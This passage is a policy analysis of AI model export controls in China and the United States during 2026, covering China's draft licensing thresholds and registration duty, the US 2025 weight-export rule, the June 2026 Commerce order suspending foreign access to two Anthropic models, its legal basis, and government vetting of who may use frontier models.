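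No released Chinese model met the training condition when ChinaTalk checked the draft against Epoch AI's estimates on 20 October. The largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the draft's 10²⁶ threshold. That threshold may reflect American rules more than the state of Chinese AI. The Biden administration used the same figure in a 2023 executive order and a January 2025 export rule, and California uses it in an AI safety law.

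Four Chinese models released since mid-2024 had more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. The largest models from DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai had near or above 1 trillion, and ChinaTalk expected these companies' next releases to exceed 2 trillion. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

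A model can have so many parameters and still fall far short of 10²⁶ operations because of a design called mixture of experts. The model contains many specialised parts but uses only a few of them for each token, the word or piece of a word that it is processing. A common approximation for the computing needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters active for each token, and D the number of tokens in training. The name of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates 2.4 trillion parameters in total, of which 95 billion are active at a time. To reach 10²⁶ operations, Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens. If all 2.4 trillion parameters were active, about 7 trillion tokens would be enough. For Chinese developers, who are short of computing power and favour this design, the size condition is thus much more likely to apply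 than the training condition. A company could also avoid it by stopping just short of 2 trillion.

The top-ten condition is the vaguest. The draft refers to public results from mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms, in China or abroad, but names none. A model could qualify through overall performance, a specialised ability, the number of calls it receives worldwide, safety, training efficiency or something else. Kimi K3 would have qualified on the Artificial Analysis index, where it was third in July and ninth in mid-September. If officials had accepted OpenRouter's figures as a measure of calls, the five Chinese models at the top of its list in July would also have qualified, even though some were presumably well behind the frontier. Officials would need only one ranking that put a model in the top ten, even if a company trying to avoid a licence could cite others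 in which it did badly.

This condition nearly makes distance from the frontier a legal test. If American models push Chinese ones out of the performance rankings, fewer Chinese models will need a licence on that ground. The Commerce Ministry also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced. But the thresholds for training and size do not change as the frontier advances, and a cheap model can stay in the top ten by usage long after better ones have appeared.

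News reports differed on how these conditions relate to the separate entry on important data, which China's internet regulator defines as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times said the restrictions cover models that were trained on important data and either have 2 trillion parameters or rank in the top ten. An Associated Press report, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, carried by Boston 25 News, gave the size and capability conditions without tying them to any kind of data. It mentioned sensitive national data only as the reason for prohibiting the export of some models.

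Suppose Alibaba trained a 3-trillion-parameter model entirely on public web pages, and a small company trained a 30-billion-parameter model on confidential maps of the power grid, which officials had classed as important data. Both models would need a licence if meeting either condition were enough, but neither would if a model had to meet both.

The two entries are almost certainly separate. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, who cite the annex to the announcement, describe important data as one ground for control and the three thresholds as alternatives under another. The data entry has its own exceptions. It does not apply if the important data can lawfully be obtained from public sources. It also does not apply if such data make up no more than 0.1% of the training data and do not substantially improve core research capabilities in the field, as long as the company takes the necessary security measures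 and the model does not reproduce the data in its answers. The firm warns that a model covered by these exceptions may still need a licence under the other entry, which would make no sense if there were a single combined test. Akin likewise lists two entries, and ChinaTalk discusses data and model capability as different kinds of control.

### Which transfers would escape the controls

Even when a model meets a threshold, the draft would treat it very differently depending on how it reaches foreign users. The details below come from the Commerce Ministry's answers and the two law firms' analyses.

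| How the technology reaches foreigners | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| It is already public through open-source release or academic papers | Not controlled |
| Foreigners use a restricted model by API, app, website or online software service | Not controlled |
| A lightweight version runs on the user's own device | Not controlled, but the ministry has not defined "lightweight" |
| A developer publishes a restricted model as open source | Licence, which may be automatic |
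| A Chinese company runs a restricted model in its own cloud or data centre abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| A Chinese company gives the weights to a foreign customer | Ordinary licence |

The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Giving a customer API access is not an export, because the customer never holds the weights. If a Chinese company copies the weights to its own server in Frankfurt, it exports them, even though no outsider receives a copy. It may qualify for an automatic licence because it keeps control of the server.

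The draft's licensing rules are fairly lenient toward open-source models. According to the text that IT之家 reprinted, companies that qualify for the streamlined procedure should in effect be able to export as soon as they report. Once the weights are public, the exemption for public technology applies, so later copies need no permission. Beijing's only chance to intervene would be just before the developer uploads the weights.

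A training technique that the developer has kept private would remain restricted even if the model's weights were published, and selling it to a foreign company would require an ordinary licence. The draft would therefore burden a Chinese developer that sells its know-how privately more than one that gives its models away.

Developers have several reasons to be cautious about these promises. Automatic licences would be available only for restricted technologies, so a developer could not use one to publish a prohibited hacking tool. The ministry's assurance about API access also refers only to restricted models, so it is unclear how the rules would treat API access to a model trained on core data. Akin notes that the ministry has not released all the details of the streamlined procedures, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal advises companies not to treat them as exemptions already in force.

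The ministry promised further help for exports among members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization if the exports involve training, technology sharing or common rules. It also spoke of supporting AI in the global South. Countries make such promises when they want foreigners to adopt their technology, and China would find these hard to keep if it stopped publishing useful models.

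### The registration duty

One part of Announcement No. 48 took effect immediately. Since 16 October, anyone exporting a technology on the proposed list has had to register with the Commerce Ministry first. Exports already under way must also be registered. The requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, allows foreigners to use Chinese technology, or undergoes a change of ownership or control that transfers its technology to foreigners. The ministry can add other situations by notice.

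Exporters must identify themselves and the recipient, and state the destination, the technology, its purpose and the expected value of the deal. They have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. ChinaTalk found no interim registration system in earlier revisions of the catalogue, and thinks the ministry is collecting data before deciding what to license.

It is unclear whether the duty covers publishing model weights. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give licensing weights as an example of letting foreigners use Chinese technology, and an open licence lets everyone use them. The registration form also has a space for exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk suggests may be meant for open-source releases and for code that companies share within their own group. However, the proposed controls exclude technology that is already public. A cautious developer with an unpublished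 model above 2 trillion parameters would register before uploading it.

Registration gives officials notice of a planned transfer while they can still object informally. It is not a licence, and the announcement does not require the ministry to approve each export. For a release on the scale of Kimi K3, this early notice might matter more than the formal rules.

The rule on changes of control is aimed at cases like Manus. ChinaTalk argues that once the catalogue is final, Beijing could require an export licence for such a sale without relying on its powers over investment. It also argues that moving the company to Singapore first would not avoid the licence requirement. The move itself could count as an export if it put Chinese technology under a foreign owner.

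China seems not to have published the final catalogue by late November 2026. Akin's analysis, dated 20 November, describes registration as still in force and the scope of the controls as unsettled. But it also treats the 15 November comment deadline as still to come, so Akin may have finished the text earlier. Until a final version takes effect, the licence requirements for large models remain a proposal, and only the registration duty binds companies.

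### Chinese releases after the draft

The draft gave companies a reason to publish quickly, because anything public before the final catalogue takes effect should escape the new controls. ChinaTalk therefore expected some developers to rush out models that would exceed the thresholds. A burst of releases in the autumn would be weak evidence that Beijing still favoured openness, since fear of later restrictions could also cause one.

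China Telecom, a state-owned telephone company, published an open-weight model, Xing4.1-Preview, in November. unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026) reports that the company pre-trained it on 8,192 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. The model has 285 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active at a time. China Telecom describes it on Hugging Face as a model for programming and long agent tasks.

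A state-owned company would probably not have published weights in November if the government had turned against open release in general. But the release does not test the proposed limits, because Xing4.1-Preview falls below them. It has about a seventh of the parameters needed to meet the size condition, and on the approximation above it would have to be trained on nearly a thousand trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. The cluster was also smaller than the 10,000 accelerators at which the draft starts to restrict the technology for linking chips.

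Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is more relevant because of its capability. It was the leading open-weight model in late November, which would probably put it in the top ten on some measure. Its weights were available, so the strongest Chinese developer willing to publish had not closed its models. This does not show that the state approved the decision, or that Moonshot would have released the weights under a final catalogue.

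### Closing the models or keeping track of them

Some commentators see the draft as a sign that China has begun to guard its lead. *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a commentary on the Hong Kong news site HK01, argues that China is among the world's best or clearly ahead in most of the listed technologies. On this account, Beijing used to worry that foreigners would cut off its supplies, but now has assets of its own to protect and bargain with. Its example is solar power, where Chinese companies helped create their own competitors by selling production lines abroad. Ryan Etzcorn of Ankura China Advisors, a consultancy, made a similar argument to The Straits Times, calling the list "more than routine maintenance" and noting its focus on industries in which China has a growing edge.

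The comparison fits solar panels better than language models. In October 2026 China was still behind the United States on every general measure of AI capability, and probably by more than in July. If Beijing restricted only technologies it led in, it would have left large models off the list, as it did in 2025. But a government that expects to catch up might put the rules in place early, and the training threshold, which no Chinese model had reached, looks like that kind of preparation.

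The HK01 article argues that the ministries want to prevent the loss of a whole technology platform together with its ownership, not to close China's models. It notes that public technology stays free and that companies can still license technology abroad. The draft's biomedical entries support this reading, and the Manus case fits it too. The draft would forbid Chinese companies to transfer ownership of certain gene therapy platforms to foreigners, but they could still license the platforms out or use them to do research and manufacturing for foreign clients.

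The other reading is that Beijing mainly wants to know what is leaving the country. If licences for open release are truly automatic, they will do little more than let officials know which models are about to become public. In the meantime, registration gives them the same information. This reading explains the exemptions for API access and public technology better than a plan to close China's models does, because a government with such a plan would be unlikely to start by approving new releases automatically.

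At present the evidence favours the second reading. Officials allowed Kimi K3's release in July, a state-owned company published weights after the draft appeared, and the ministry has publicly committed itself to open source. The policy could still change. The ministry has not yet fully published the procedures that separate automatic licences from those officials consider case by case, and it could tighten those procedures without adding any models to the catalogue.

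The risk of misuse does not explain the whole draft either. The ministry gave it as a main reason for acting, and the entries on malicious code and vulnerability discovery are plainly about hacking. But a government worried above all about dangerous users would not exempt API access to its most capable models, much less license their publication automatically. ChinaTalk classes the rules on frontier models as mainly protecting intellectual property and those on hacking as protecting state security, and adds that Xi Jinping treats the two aims as connected.

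China probably took some details of the draft from other countries' rules. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told the Associated Press that the proposal could be seen as a response to Western countries' own sovereignty requirements for AI and other technologies. The figure of 10²⁶ operations matches earlier American rules, and the ministry referred to international practice. But the draft would control something different from the June order to Anthropic, which stopped foreigners from using two models. The draft would let foreigners use any restricted model over the internet.

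## United States: from a rule on model weights to the June 2026 order to Anthropic

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad but did not restrict API access, almost the same distinction that China's ministries proposed in October 2026. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it, and turned to promoting American AI overseas. In June 2026 it barred all foreigners from using two American models, even over the internet. American models led the world in general capability throughout this period, so their lead alone cannot explain why policy changed direction twice.

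### The 2025 control on model weights

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports of technology with both civilian and military uses, published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also added an entry, 4E091, to the government's list of controlled items. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. According to *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), a guide to the rule by the American law firm WilmerHale, the count includes later training such as fine-tuning. For example, if a closed model's main training run used 9 × 10²⁵ operations and fine-tuning used another 2 × 10²⁵, the entry covered the finished weights because the total was 1.1 × 10²⁶. The entry did not necessarily cover a model's architecture or supporting code, whereas China's draft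 covers both.

Exporting such weights to any country required a licence. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, another law firm's analysis, explains that officials would presume approval for companies from a group of close allies and presume denial for everyone else. The group covered 18 foreign destinations, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A separate exception let companies based in these places receive weights without a licence. They could also store the weights in a third country, outside China and other countries of concern, if the data centre met American security standards. The exception's terms are in *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of its regulations.

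The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) regulated where model weights were stored. BIS said in the rule that it was placing no new restrictions on APIs or user applications. Officials would probably have refused a Brazilian company a copy of a controlled model, but the company could still have bought access to it. Under Farrell and Newman's theory of chokepoints, a leading country that wants influence should sell access while withholding the weights.

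Open-weight models needed no licence, however capable. BIS described this as its general practice and cited a 2024 report by NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. NTIA had recommended that the government monitor open models to decide whether to act. It proposed watching the best closed models as an early warning, because open ones were likely to reach similar capabilities within months or years.

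This exemption limited what the control on closed models could achieve. A closed model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations needed no licence, even if it was better than every open model. Above the threshold, the control was useful only while the closed model was better than any model a buyer could download.

The rule also covered some foreign models. The National Law Review notes that weights trained anywhere in the world came under US export regulations if the training facility was built around American AI chips. The exemption for published models also applied to foreign developers, so they could avoid the controls by publishing their weights.

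BIS gave two kinds of reason for the control. The first, which matches the danger explanation, was that advanced models could help people without expert training make chemical or biological weapons, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. The second, which matches the distance explanation, was that national security required the United States to keep its technological lead. BIS did not say which mattered more. It said the risk of theft or diversion might be most acute at the frontier, which it defined as the largest and most advanced models at any given time.

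The chip provisions are better evidence that officials were thinking about how far other countries were from the frontier. BIS limited how much computing power an approved company from outside the allied group could install in any one country. The limits rose eightfold between the start of 2025 and 2027. BIS chose them to keep each company's clusters about 12 months, "or one generation", behind the size it expected the most advanced models to need. This measured the gap in hardware, but a country can be closer in capability than its hardware suggests, as China was by mid-2026.

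### From restriction to promotion

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced it would not enforce it. The department's reasons appear in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Commerce called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said dropping it would help the United States stay at the forefront of AI and maintain its global dominance. It later told the GAO that it had acted to protect industry from the rule's harmful effects.

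The Biden and Trump administrations had the same aim but drew opposite conclusions from it. The obvious difference is the change of president, since nothing happened to the American lead in the four months between the two announcements that would account for the reversal. DeepSeek had released R1 in January, but if the distance explanation is right, a narrowing gap should have led officials to tighten controls.

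But Commerce had not repealed the rule. The GAO concluded in May 2026 that it remained legally in effect and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. On 7 August 2026 the official code still contained the exception for weights under entry 4E091. An American company that sends closed weights abroad therefore relies on Commerce's promise not to enforce the rule, and the National Law Review points out that Commerce could resume enforcement without new rulemaking. Commerce sent a draft replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. Its regulatory plan then committed it to issuing, by 30 September, a replacement that would take effect without prior public comment.

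The Trump administration set out its own approach in *America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025. The plan recommended that the government encourage open-source and open-weight models, which it said could become global standards in some areas of business and research. It let developers decide whether to publish their models. It also proposed exporting complete packages of American AI, including chips, models and applications, so that allies would not turn to rivals. The same day, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for these exports.

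Chip policy moved in the same direction. Nvidia resumed sales of H20 chips to China that July, three months after the letter that required a licence for them. The government published no document explaining the reversal. In January 2026 Commerce began to consider exports of the more powerful H200 chips to China case by case. It attached nine conditions, one of which requires cloud companies that receive the chips to promise not to transfer model weights trained on them.

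The US government was encouraging companies to publish weights while the country led and a rival was catching up. A simple claim that leaders close their models does not predict this. However, the government did not ask anyone in the Action Plan to publish a frontier model, and the companies with the best models kept them closed for their own reasons. The government could therefore promote open models slightly behind the frontier without giving away the lead. In the worked example above, the success of Chinese open models raises K, the lasting loss of users to another country, which makes openness more attractive even to a leader.

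### The June 2026 order, day by day

Anthropic showed a preview of its Mythos model to a small group of partners in April 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to let the government examine advanced models before release. The order stated explicitly that this review was voluntary and created no licensing requirement.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. The two models have similar technical foundations (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with extra restrictions and Mythos 5 only to trusted partners. According to an Axios report quoted in *The Once and Future Fable 2*, a commentary on the episode, a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and that officials had not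 objected.

Axios's unnamed sources said that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June to share a report about a weakness in the safeguards meant to stop the public model from helping with hacking. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

The Commerce Department's letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. The public first learned of the letter from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official then confirmed that Commerce had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping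 US Order* (2026).

Commerce had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access. The company could not check its customers' nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. According to a law firm's article republished on Mondaq, the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. If so, the company had little choice. Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic complied but objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only spoken evidence. It also argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do what the government feared from Fable 5. This resembles the foreign availability argument against export controls, except that the equivalent product was American and Commerce could have restricted it too. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe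 releases, but only through a process set out in law.

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, while both American models were still offline. Foreign customers could download it at once, but it was a poor substitute for the American models in hacking. Bloomberg published a copy of Lutnick's letter the same day, and *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) cites it. The government never published the letter in the Federal Register, its official journal.

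In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It gave no exemption for Fable 5. The law firm Mayer Brown, in an article on Mondaq, says this letter came one week after the first, but the dates it gives are two weeks apart.

Commerce lifted its restrictions on both models on 30 June, according to a Congressional Research Service report described by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American institutions, even though the licence requirement had ended. This restriction fits with the government's broader selection of users in the following months. Anthropic had meanwhile changed its privacy policy so that it could collect information on users' citizenship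 and nationality. With that information, the company may be able to cut off foreigners and keep serving Americans if Commerce sends a similar letter.

Security risk explains the order better than distance from the frontier does. The order came a day after a specific security report, applied to Britain and Canada as much as to China, and ended after 18 days although the American lead had not grown. A government protecting its lead would have had little reason to exclude its allies. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that national security concerns were behind the limits, and MLex's *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* reports that he presented the limits as progress towards rules for the whole industry.

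The order applied only to foreigners, but this is weak evidence of whether officials cared more about misuse or about national advantage. An American criminal could have misused the same weakness, so a rule meant to prevent misuse might have been expected to cover Americans too. However, Commerce was using export law, which gives it no general power over what Americans do with a product at home, and that could explain the limit.

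### The legal case for the order

Lutnick's letter cited two sources of authority. Under section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Commerce may place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Under section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, BIS may tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

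The second authority fits the order badly. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But the regulation is about particular countries, and the order covered every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to impose such a broad licence requirement. The government could reply that someone in a friendly country might pass on access, but it would need to argue that this was a real risk for all foreigners.

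The first authority has no such link to military users, so it looks like a better basis for a worldwide order. But it applies only to technologies, and it is unclear whether an AI model is one. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. Instructions for machining a turbine blade, for example, are technology because a factory needs them to produce the blade. A model that answers questions fits this definition less easily, and the letter does not identify any item that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 is needed to develop, produce or use.

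BIS's earlier rule does not settle the matter. It classified model weights under 4E091, where the E marks technology (D marks software), but it also described AI models as "software programs". BIS could argue that the weights are technology, but the letter to Anthropic named the models themselves, and Mayer Brown says Commerce had never before treated a whole model as controlled technology. The regulations do list "models" among the forms technology can take, but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, long before large language models existed.

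If a model counts as software, the second authority might still apply, since it covers any item subject to the regulations. But the government would then have to rely on the military-intelligence provision to justify an order against all foreigners.

Even if a model is a controlled item, Commerce has to show that using it over the internet counts as an export, although the weights stay in the data centre. BIS took the position in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied on these opinions for years, and the opinions were still on the agency's website when it sent the letter. The Diffusion Rule's assurance about APIs was consistent with them.

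Commerce instead described access to the models as a "release". In export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, so companies sometimes need licences to share it with their own foreign engineers. This reasoning is fairly strong for a foreign employee who can copy a model's weights, but much weaker for a customer who sees only the model's answers.

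The government's best reply may be that the models' answers can themselves help attackers. If a foreign user asks a model to write working attack code and receives it, something useful to an attacker has left the country. Mayer Brown suggests a similar, narrow reading, in which BIS is concerned with what the models can produce for hackers and does not claim authority over AI models in general. That reading would support a control on hacking requests, but it is a poor reason to stop a foreign customer from using the model to translate a contract.

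If a court accepted the broad reading, Commerce would have power over far more than AI developers. Any company whose cloud software helps foreigners find security flaws might need a licence, and so might one whose foreign staff maintain its AI systems. As a more orderly alternative, Mayer Brown proposes that BIS could publish a temporary entry on its control list stating which technical features of a model trigger a licence requirement, so that every developer would know the threshold in advance.

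### The lawsuit and the pending bill

Legion LegalTech, one of Anthropic's customers, challenged the order in court, though Anthropic itself did not. Legion makes software for lawyers and has staff in Canada who lost access to Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to restore its access while the case proceeded, to prevent the destruction of its business, according to Mealey's *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic’s Top-Line AI Restored* (2026). In Legion LegalTech v. United States, the company asks the court to cancel the directive, arguing among other things that Commerce exceeded the powers Congress gave it.

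Commerce lifted the restrictions a week later, so Legion no longer needs emergency relief. Courts often dismiss a case once the plaintiff has nothing left to gain, although they sometimes let it proceed if the government could easily repeat what it did. Legion could argue that it could, because Commerce withdrew the licence requirement without conceding that it lacked the power to impose it. No court seems to have ruled on whether the June order was lawful.

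Congress could settle part of the dispute by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the 2018 Act to let BIS regulate remote access to items covered by the export regulations. The bill was still pending when Mayer Brown wrote, shortly after the second letter. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators believe BIS lacks this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators also propose bills to clarify powers an agency may already have.

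The Act would settle the question about API access but not the one about technology, because Commerce would still have to show that the model was an item covered by the regulations. For a closed model above 10²⁶ operations, it could cite entry 4E091, if that entry is still in the code when the bill passes. For other models, it would need either a new entry on the control list or a convincing argument that the regulations already cover the model as technology or software.

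### What export law can do about open weights

None of these arguments gives Commerce much control over a model once its developer has published the weights. American export law treats the ways of sharing a model very differently:

| How a foreigner gets the model | Position under US export law after June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Downloads published weights | No licence under entry 4E091 |
| Receives unpublished weights of a closed model above 10²⁶ operations | Licence or exception required on paper, but Commerce does not enforce the rule |
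| Uses a closed model through an API | Not an export under the advisory opinions, though Commerce required a licence for two models in June 2026 |
| Has access to unpublished weights while working in the United States | May count as an export, with an exemption in the 2025 rule for permanent staff of companies from the US or allied countries |

The export regulations give published information a special status, and the 2025 rule applied that status to published model weights. WilmerHale cautions that a model's licence terms affect whether its weights count as published. A developer that lets anyone download its weights has probably published them, but one that gives them only to selected researchers probably has not.

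If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, the letter of 12 June would have come too late to affect copies already abroad. Paul, Weiss, a New York law firm, similarly warned in discussing the episode that government action after a release may fail when a model is open source.

It is untested whether Commerce could lawfully stop a developer from uploading its weights. While the weights are still private, Commerce might send the developer a letter requiring a licence to share them with foreigners, which would cover posting them on a public website. The developer could answer that publishing the weights takes them outside the regulations. It would probably also claim a constitutional right to publish, an argument that American courts considered in the 1990s in disputes over encryption software. China's draft avoids the first objection by requiring a licence for the open-source release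 itself.

Export law gives Washington even less power over foreign open models. The government cannot stop Moonshot from uploading weights in Beijing, but it can make such models harder to train by limiting sales of advanced chips and attaching conditions like those on the H200. Khawam argues that controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. Chips are the most obvious one, because a developer needs them before it has weights to publish.

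Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter in 2026 urging Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". ComplexDiscovery, a technology news site, reports that the number of signatories roughly doubled within a day and that OpenAI and Google, which keep their best models closed, added their names. Many of the signatories sell hardware, cloud services or software that customers can use with open models, so commercial interest alone could explain their support.

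So far the government has gone along with them. Its August 2026 framework for reviewing new models leaves out open-weight models, although Forkast reports that the government has signalled this could change as the technology advances. An open-weight model with the hacking ability that alarmed officials in June would therefore be exempt from review.

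## United States: government selection of who may use new models

In April 2026 Anthropic itself chose which organisations could use its first Mythos model. By July, unnamed sources had told reporters that such choices needed the government's approval. The White House denied this. Congress had passed no law on the subject. The government's influence came from an executive order on voluntary reviews, a request to OpenAI, and the precedent of the June letters to Anthropic.

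### Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic called its programme for early users Project Glasswing. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that models like Mythos could find long-overlooked flaws in important software, and that Anthropic wanted selected partners to strengthen their defences before the technology became widely available. OpenAI ran a similar consortium, Daybreak, for its own cybersecurity model. According to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), each company decided which businesses and agencies to admit, and those admitted often included major corporate customers.

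A head start on repairs is valuable to customers, so the companies had a commercial reason for these programmes as well as a safety one. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the resulting access rules as fragmented and ad hoc, with different terms for different users.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump had planned to sign an order on frontier models in late May. That version reportedly gave the government 90 days with a new model before release (TechTarget, 2026). Trump called off the signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The order he signed on 2 June allowed up to 30 days.

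*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in full in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary review. They were to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer could ask whether its model qualified, give the government access to it, and work with officials to select the "trusted partners" that would receive the model early.

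The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. If a developer gives agencies a model on 1 March and they use the whole period, hospitals and banks on the partner list could have it on 31 March. The order sets no date for the later public release, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

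Some government testing was already routine. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models before and after release. The bigger changes were that the NSA could decide which models were covered and officials could help choose who used them. Both changes applied only to developers that volunteered. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review would have gaps if major developers stayed out or officials defined the covered models too narrowly.

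The order fits the explanation based on danger better than the one based on distance from the frontier. Its test covers only hacking, so a model could lead the world in mathematics or medicine without qualifying for review.

### GPT-5.6 and Gold Eagle

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, two weeks after Commerce's first letter to Anthropic. Instead it began with a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes the company's statement and a post in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

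Accounts differ on who chose the partners. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes them as entities that the federal government had vetted. OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government, which could mean that officials just received a list or that they could remove names from it. OpenAI's statement is first-hand, but the company had an interest in downplaying the government's role.

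In mid-July the administration launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the June order had called for. The order's description of its work covered coordinating the search for software flaws, confirming the ones found and deciding which to patch first, with no mention of choosing users. But one of CNBC's unnamed sources said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of which companies got new models. A source also said future rounds of Glasswing and Daybreak would need explicit approval for each partner.

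A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, treats it as settled that control has passed to the White House, but she relies on the same CNBC report without independently confirming it.

OpenAI's public statement confirms that officials asked for a limited release and that the company agreed. The claim that officials now pick individual users comes from unnamed sources. The White House denial could be literally true even if the sources are right, because a company that follows every request still formally makes its own decisions.

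The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result licensing in all but name. It argues that Commerce's treatment of Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, so OpenAI's consent is weak evidence that it felt free to refuse. The think tank is a fierce critic of Trump, but its view also has support on the right. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute described the arrangement as a "de facto licensing regime". The best test would be a company that declined a request and released its model anyway, but none seems to have done so.

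Competition from China gave the administration a reason to hold back on regulation. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 the same week as Gold Eagle, and David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, warned that the United States would lose the race if it burdened itself with rules that other countries ignored. A narrowing gap can therefore push the leading country towards release and the follower towards control.

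### The unpublished release framework

The administration finished its framework for voluntary reviews by 3 August and showed it to leading AI companies at the White House the next day, but declined to publish the text. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling", according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the rulebook's contents, based on other news reports and a person familiar with the briefing. A model is reportedly covered if it is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents a national security risk. Nolan's source said that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" was clearly defined. Officials from several agencies would review the models, and they wanted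 versions nearly ready to launch, not early ones.

If the reports are right, the framework requires a model to be at the frontier as well as dangerous by the June order's test. Suppose a model that can break into company networks qualifies for review in August because nothing better exists. A second developer's model with the same ability might not qualify the following spring, when better models are on sale, although it could do as much harm. The frontier condition makes sense if officials think review achieves little once an equivalent model is available, but a government mainly concerned with its lead would also be likely to adopt it.

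The exclusion of open-weight models is harder to explain by danger, since nobody can withdraw their weights after release. Officials may have reasoned that American open models trail the closed ones and that Chinese developers would not volunteer for a review in Washington. Some makers of open models were unhappy to be left out. Nolan reports a worry that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

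During the review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, record in detail who used it, and limit their own staff's access. This could affect AI research inside the companies, which often use their own models before release. A 30-day limit on staff access would reduce a leading developer's head start, but it is unclear how strict the limit is.

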